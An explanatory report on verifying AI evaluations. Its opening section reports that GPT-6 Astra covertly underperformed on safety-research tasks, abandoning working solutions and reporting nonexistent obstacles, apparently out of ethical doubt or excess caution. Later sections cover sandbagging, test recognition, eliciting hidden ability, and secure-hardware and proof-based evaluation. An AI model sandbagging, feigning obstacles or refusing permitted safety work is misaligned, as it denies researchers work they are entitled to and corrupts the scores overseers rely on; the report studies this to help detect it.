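On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had abandoned working solutions on safety research and reported obstacles that did not exist. Its researchers built pairs of coding tasks to test whether the work's apparent purpose affected this behaviour. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, the code in each pair differed only in its names, comments and documentation. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work looked like safety research and about 16 percent when it looked like research on making models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed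 essentially no gap.

OpenAI then left out various runs to see what explained the difference:

| Runs left out | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those whose written reasoning stated an intention to hold back secretly | 4.7 |
| Also those whose written reasoning contained any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Searching the model's reasoning for a stated plan to hold back would therefore have missed most of the problem. The ethical doubts statistically account for nearly all of it, but the runs with doubts may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the doubts were the cause. In another result quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the gap grew by half when the researchers told the model to be careful, which fits excessive caution as an explanation.

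OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was lowering its scores to hide its abilities or influence decisions about its release, though it could not exclude motives that left no trace in the written reasoning. The motive matters for predicting what the model will do next, but a lower score can mislead a checker whatever its cause. If a company restricts any model that completes at least 12 percent of a set of dangerous tasks, a model able to complete 16 percent would escape restriction when the test's wording lowered its score to 10 percent. A checker would need about 490 independent graded items with each wording to detect this six-point gap four times out of five.

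Evidence that models recognise tests has grown quickly. In December 2025, UK AISI reported that models could sometimes underperform on purpose ("sandbag") when researchers told them to, but it had seen no sign of them doing so spontaneously. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports examples of sandbagging in OpenAI's own 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says the later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra.

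Even ordinary test results are harder to interpret when a model may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that some of the new models' biology scores had fallen slightly and worries that sandbagging was the cause. The drop could equally be noise or a real loss of skill, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. OpenAI treated both models as highly capable in biology anyway, so it did not have to rely on those scores.

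### Bringing out hidden ability

The most direct remedy is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the tested skill. Suppose a model solves 10 percent of 200 tasks. Evaluators train it on correct solutions to 20 of them, and its success rate on the other 180 rises to 60 percent. The model probably did not learn that much from 20 examples, so it probably had the ability already. The evaluators can check by giving the same training to a model known to lack the skill. If an attacker could do the same fine-tuning, it hardly matters for safety whether the training revealed the ability or created it.

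Fine-tuning needs correct solutions, though, and for a dangerous task somebody would have to write dangerous instructions. Evaluators can train on similar but harmless tasks instead and hope that the effect transfers, but that adds another substitute. They can also reward the model for good attempts without supplying solutions, but this works only if the model sometimes makes a good attempt.

OpenAI's investigation of Astra gives some encouragement. During one stage of training, the gap between the model's performance on safety and capabilities work had grown from almost nothing to 6 points. When researchers subtracted the changes associated with one set of training data from the finished model, its performance on safety tasks improved and the gap disappeared. Other experiments did not show that this data alone caused the problem. The subtraction required access to the model's internal numbers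 and training history, so an outside checker who can only send the model questions could not have tried it.

A checker with less access can repeat OpenAI's comparison by giving the model the same task with different stated purposes. A gap between the scores is good evidence that the wording affects them, but finding no gap is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. The checker can also compare the result with the model's scores on related harmless skills, or with a forecast sealed before training. If the model does much worse on dangerous biology than expected from its other biology scores, the developer should have to explain why.

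A separate team could also measure how well the evaluators detect hidden abilities. It could train several models to fail at a harmless skill unless the prompt contains a secret password, mix them with models that really lack the skill, and ask the evaluators to tell which is which. Even a perfect result would leave some doubt, because an ability hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than one that a model suppresses without having been deliberately trained to.

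How thoroughly evaluators must draw out a model's abilities depends on the danger. For misuse, they only have to bring out as much ability as an attacker could. To give evaluators an advantage over attackers, Barnett and Thiergart suggest letting them fine-tune the model and test versions that have had no safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. For a model that might cause harm on its own, evaluators have to get close to the limit of what it can do, and no one yet knows how to show that they have.

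## Showing a regulator or rival state that an AI evaluation was genuine

Even a well-designed evaluation will not convince anyone who suspects that the developer tested a weaker model, saw the questions in advance or published only its most favorable run. An outside checker could resolve these doubts by testing its own copy of the model, but the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are among the developer's most valuable secrets. The evaluator also has to keep its questions secret, because a developer that learns them can train on them and spoil the test.

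For now, readers of a published score usually have to trust the one party that reported it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark (a standard test). Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 percent about half the time.

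### One procedure, step by step

Researchers have proposed most of the parts of a procedure that would protect both secrets. Put together, they would work like this:

1. Before training, the developer seals a predicted score and a range, just as a weapons laboratory could seal a predicted yield.
2. The evaluator deposits a hash of the questions, the marking rules, and the tools and number of attempts the model will get.
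3. After training, but before seeing any questions, the developer deposits a hash of the model's weights.
4. Both sides load their encrypted files into a computer that neither can look inside.
5. The computer checks the files against the hashes, runs the test, and releases only the score and a signed statement of which files it used.
6. The developer opens the sealed prediction, and the regulator compares it with the score.

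Suppose the developer predicted that its model would solve 12 percent of 200 dangerous tasks, with a range of 7 to 17 percent, and the model solves 31, or 15.5 percent. The prediction was good, but a regulator with a limit of 20 percent may still be unsure whether the model is below it, because 31 successes in 200 are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from 11 to 21 percent. The regulator would need a larger test, rather than a better forecast, to narrow that range.

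The procedure also needs a record of every run, because a published result can be genuine at every step above and still mislead if the company picked it from many runs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which one company tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. On a test of dangerous abilities, a company would want the lowest score instead. If 27 equally able models each had a true success rate of 12 percent on the 200 tasks and their errors were independent, the lowest score would typically be about 8 percent.

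### Hardware that signs what it ran

The computer in the fourth step could be a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed-off part of a machine that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. Trask and colleagues explain how enclaves work. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check signatures made with them. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts the enclave's memory. It also hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the list of hashes. The signed list is called an attestation.

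Each side checks the attestation before sending anything secret. It confirms the signature, compares the hashes with those of the software it expects, and looks for a random number it just supplied, so that no one can reuse an old attestation. A matching hash is only useful to someone who knows what the software does. Ideally the software is public, and anyone can rebuild it and get the same hash.

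An enclave will run a program even if it is designed to cheat. For example, the developer's code could copy out the questions if it had network access. Both sides therefore have to approve all the code, but some of it is secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code if the software can confirm that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, such as addition, that cannot send data anywhere.

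*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that produces a signed statement tying an evaluation's result to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The statement goes into a public log. A customer who later uses the model in another enclave gets a similar statement showing that the reply came from the model with that score.

The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in an enclave on ordinary processors, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same work cost $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU). Using processors instead of a GPU therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave then slightly more than doubled it. Newer GPUs have a secure mode, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts its overhead at under 7 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model and close to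 zero for a 70-billion-parameter model.

Model size is a tighter limit than speed. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory even at one byte per parameter, while an Nvidia H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported, relying on an earlier source, that the secure mode did not yet work across several GPUs. Trask and colleagues still list clusters of secure chips as future work.

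### Google's double-blind pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own set of prompts. An earlier trial, by Anthropic and the UK institute in 2024, had involved only public material, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software for both trials.

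The pilot's main achievement was that two organisations trusted an enclave with real secrets. Trask and colleagues write that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing does. But the pilot would not have satisfied a suspicious regulator, and their paper discloses most of the reasons:

- Google's model relied on proprietary code that the team could not remove in time. AVERI could not inspect all of it and accepted the arrangement anyway.
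- Nobody outside Google could rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy, because the build uses private keys.
- Google's own service signed and checked the attestation.
- AVERI's staff judged the model's answers themselves, so the attestation could show how the answers were produced but not that the marking was right.

An enclave is meant to be secure unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together to break it. In this case the cloud company also owned the model, so the evaluators' questions were on machines run by the company they were meant to be hidden from. That may be acceptable between partners, but a regulator would do better to insist on another company's cloud. The paper also gives no scores, so outsiders learned that the method ran but not how the model scored.

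A rival state has a harder problem, because the developer's side controls the building where the evaluation runs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that today's enclaves are not designed to withstand someone with physical access to the machine. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider the enclave method mostly solved in principle, but doubt that existing chips could resist a determined government. They suggest using a data centre that both states trust, or having inspectors watch the test. Both options require the host's cooperation, as CORRTEX did.

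Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several makers, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. This makes a false score harder to produce but a leak more likely, because one compromised chip is enough to expose the model or the questions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a separate device that would tap a data centre's network traffic and process it for later checking, so that the two sides don't need a processor they both trust.

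### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The checker has to trust the mathematics and the program that checks the proof, but not the developer's hardware.

One of the main building blocks is a procedure called sumcheck. Suppose the developer claims that the formula f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy adds up to 11 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. (The four values are 0, 2, 3 and 6.) A checker could easily add up four values, but with thirty variables there would be about a billion. Sumcheck avoids that work:

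1. The developer adds up the cases for y and sends what is left, 5x + 3. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 3 + 8 = 11, as claimed.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 7. The formula 5x + 3 now gives 38, so f(7, 0) and f(7, 1) should add up to 38.
3. The developer sends f(7, y), which is 10y + 14. The checker tries y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 14 + 24 = 38.
4. The checker picks a random y, say 4. The formula 10y + 14 gives 54. The checker works out f(7, 4) from the original formula and also gets 54.

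The checker has used the original formula once instead of four times. With thirty variables, the checker would still use the formula only once, after thirty rounds. A developer who falsely claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula in some round. The false formula and the true one are different straight lines, so they agree at one point at most. If the checker draws from billions of numbers, it is extremely unlikely to pick the one where they agree.

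Language models mostly multiply matrices, and each entry in the product is a sum of this kind. In a real proof, the formula contains the model's secret weights, so the checker cannot do the last step alone. The developer proves the value that the committed weights give at that one point, and further cryptography hides the numbers the two sides exchange.

Checking a proof is cheap, but making one is not. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving a model's calculation takes between about ten and a thousand times as long as doing it. Their survey covers several systems, including *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which can prove a test of a model on inputs that an auditor chooses. The reported times come from different machines and settings, so they allow only a rough comparison:

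| System | Model size, in parameters | Reported proving speed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | 0.27 billion | 86 tokens a minute |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |
| Attestable, a commercial system | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second |

For a 13-billion-parameter model, zkLLM would need 4.6 days on one GPU to cover a test of 500 questions with 2,048 tokens each. A regulator could accept that delay, but tests in which a model works for hours as an agent use far more text. Ten million tokens would take more than two days even at Attestable's speed for a 31-billion-parameter model, and the leading models are much larger. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) handles a 70-billion-parameter model, but that model's weights are public, so the method does not solve the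 problem for a developer with a secret model.

Proofs are also practical only for a version of the model converted to whole numbers. Models normally use floating-point numbers, which make calculations harder to prove. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) estimates that proving the main multiplications in one layer of a 14-billion-parameter model, for one token, would take 34 hours with floating-point numbers. With whole numbers it took 95 seconds. But rounding a model's numbers can change its answers. In Schnabl and colleagues' enclave, which had a similar limitation, a compressed Llama model scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge test, while a version with more precise numbers scored 58.9 percent on a GPU, though part of the gap came from other differences in the setup. A regulator should therefore ask the company to deploy the version it tested or show that the two versions perform alike.

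A valid proof may also establish less than it seems to. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) points out that a proof of a benchmark score shows only that some set of weights can reach it. Tying the proof to the model in use requires a hash of the weights. Xia and colleagues found a practical example in a reworked public version of zkLLM. When they changed the values of the weights, the proof still passed because of a fault in the code, not the mathematics. The code did not connect the weights to the claim, so a regulator who trusted the program could have accepted a proof about the wrong model.

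Faster methods give weaker assurance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check in which the developer commits to a record of the whole calculation and then reveals a small part of it. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds for a model of 7 billion parameters. But the developer has to reveal some of the weights in each check. Spot checks can also miss small deviations, just as a short record of predictions may not reveal a small miss rate.

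### What a genuine score leaves open

| Question | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Did the committed model answer the committed questions? | Yes, if the chip is secure and both sides approved the code | Yes, if the proof covers both the weights and the questions |
| Is the score correct? | Yes, if the marking took place inside the enclave | Yes, if the proof covers the marking |
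| Do customers get the same model? | Only if it also runs in an enclave when they use it | Only if the developer proves that too |
| Did the test bring out the model's full ability? | No | No |
| Does the test measure a real danger? | No | No |
| Is there a stronger model elsewhere? | No | No |

Developers often change a model between outside testing and release, so customers may not get the version that was tested. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a secure log of every version, which could show that the released model differs from the tested one by only a few small changes. A small change can still matter, so the log would mainly help a regulator decide when to repeat the test.

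Secrecy makes it harder to bring out a model's full ability. If the model underperforms, its attested score will be genuine but too low. A good evaluator uses the results so far to decide what to try next, but inside an enclave both sides would have to approve every new piece of code. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors in a trusted data centre might bring out more of the model's ability, because they could have much fuller access to it.

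No test of a declared model can rule out an undeclared one. States could look for signs of one in other ways, such as interviews, whistleblower protection, and intelligence work. Scher and Thiergart expect that other countries would notice many economic and military uses of a very capable model but might not notice its use for AI research or hacking.

States could also track chips. Inspectors would compare the total work a data centre has declared with what its chips could have done. This comparison is inexact because developers often repeat some calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations may take 1.5 × 10²⁵. A developer that falsely claimed to have done this would have a third of the declared computing left for a secret model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of chip tracking and inspections, does not cover consumer GPUs or ordinary processors, and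 whether someone could use those to break an agreement remains an open question.

### Making developers predict

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that regulators demand predictions as well as results, adapting the process by which the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new aircraft. A company would need permission from a new federal agency before training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. In its application, the company would predict the model's benchmark scores at several checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different stages of training. It would have to give each prediction a tolerance range and justify it, for example with results from smaller models. If the agency found the arguments unreasonable, it would probably refuse permission.

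The company would then test each training checkpoint, using methods that bring out the model's full ability. If a score fell outside its predicted range, the company would have to revise its predictions for later checkpoints. If the new predictions were much higher, it would have to strengthen its security and safety measures. In an extreme case, such as a model that matched the best existing ones a third of the way through training, the regulator could order a pause.

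The proposal sensibly balances two incentives, since a company that predicts too high has to pay for unnecessary safeguards and one that predicts too low risks a pause. The balance will not always hold, because a leading company may already have strong security for other reasons and would then spend little extra by predicting too high. *Certified Safe* also allows wide ranges for especially novel models, and a range of 20 to 90 percent would rarely miss. The regulator could discourage such wide ranges by scoring them for width as well as accuracy and publishing the record. It should also keep the original predictions, because a company that revises its forecast after every miss can end up looking accurate.

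A company could also deliberately lower a model's score to match its prediction. Suppose it predicted a score of 30 to 40 percent halfway through training, and the model is heading for 48 percent. The company could hold back useful training data until after the checkpoint, or put less effort into drawing out the model's abilities. If it really builds a weaker model, the public may be safer, but the match isn't evidence of the company's skill at predicting. The company can also restore the missing ability later. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can add as much ability as 5 to 20 times more training compute. A regulator would have to use its own methods to test the finished model as well as the checkpoints.

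Scher and Thiergart suggest that a checker could rerun part of a training run and see whether it produces the same weights, which could expose some of this. Suppose the developer saved the model at 2,000 points and secretly departed from its declared method in a fifth of the stretches between them. A regulator who repeated 14 randomly chosen stretches would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one where the developer had departed from the method, using 0.7 percent of the original computing. The check requires the developer to run its chips in a way that gives exactly repeatable results. It fails if the developer wrote the slowdown into its declared method, so someone has to judge whether that method makes sense.

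*Certified Safe* recognises that a company might report false test data or deploy a different model from the one the regulator approved. Attestation that signs each checkpoint's score together with the checkpoint's hash would make both much harder, and the regulator could concentrate on whether the predictions and tests were any good.

### What the rules require now

*Certified Safe* is only a proposal, and existing rules require much less. As Heim and Koessler describe it, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can estimate the amount of computing before training, and the computing provider can confirm the figure later. But a regulator cannot tell from that figure what the model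 will be able to do.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring a forecast of abilities. Signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. These estimates are useful for planning, but each company defines its own tiers and decides when a model has reached one, so an outsider would find it hard to show that a forecast was wrong.

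Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor with access to a company's records could compare its forecasts with its results, but only if the company had written the forecasts down. A voluntary American framework, ordered in June 2026, gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare. By then the main training is over, so it is too late to seal a prediction of its outcome. The Information reported in November that the administration would not release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials privately ask for forecasts.

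As far as outsiders can tell, none of these rules requires a developer to record a predicted test score before training and let someone else compare it with the actual score.

Voluntary standards have not filled the gap either. The evaluation cards that Reuel and colleagues propose would gather what is publicly known about a test, such as who ran it and with what settings. Their framework includes registering an evaluation's design in advance, which would make it harder to change the questions or the scoring after seeing the answers, but the cards leave this to separate registration systems. Registering a design also does not involve predicting the score. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on private evaluations to inform voluntary standards, but that work concerns how to run a test securely.

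A developer that expects to cross the EU's computing threshold already has to notify the Commission. The EU could fairly easily add a checkable prediction to this notice, in the form of a sealed range for the model's score on a few named tests.
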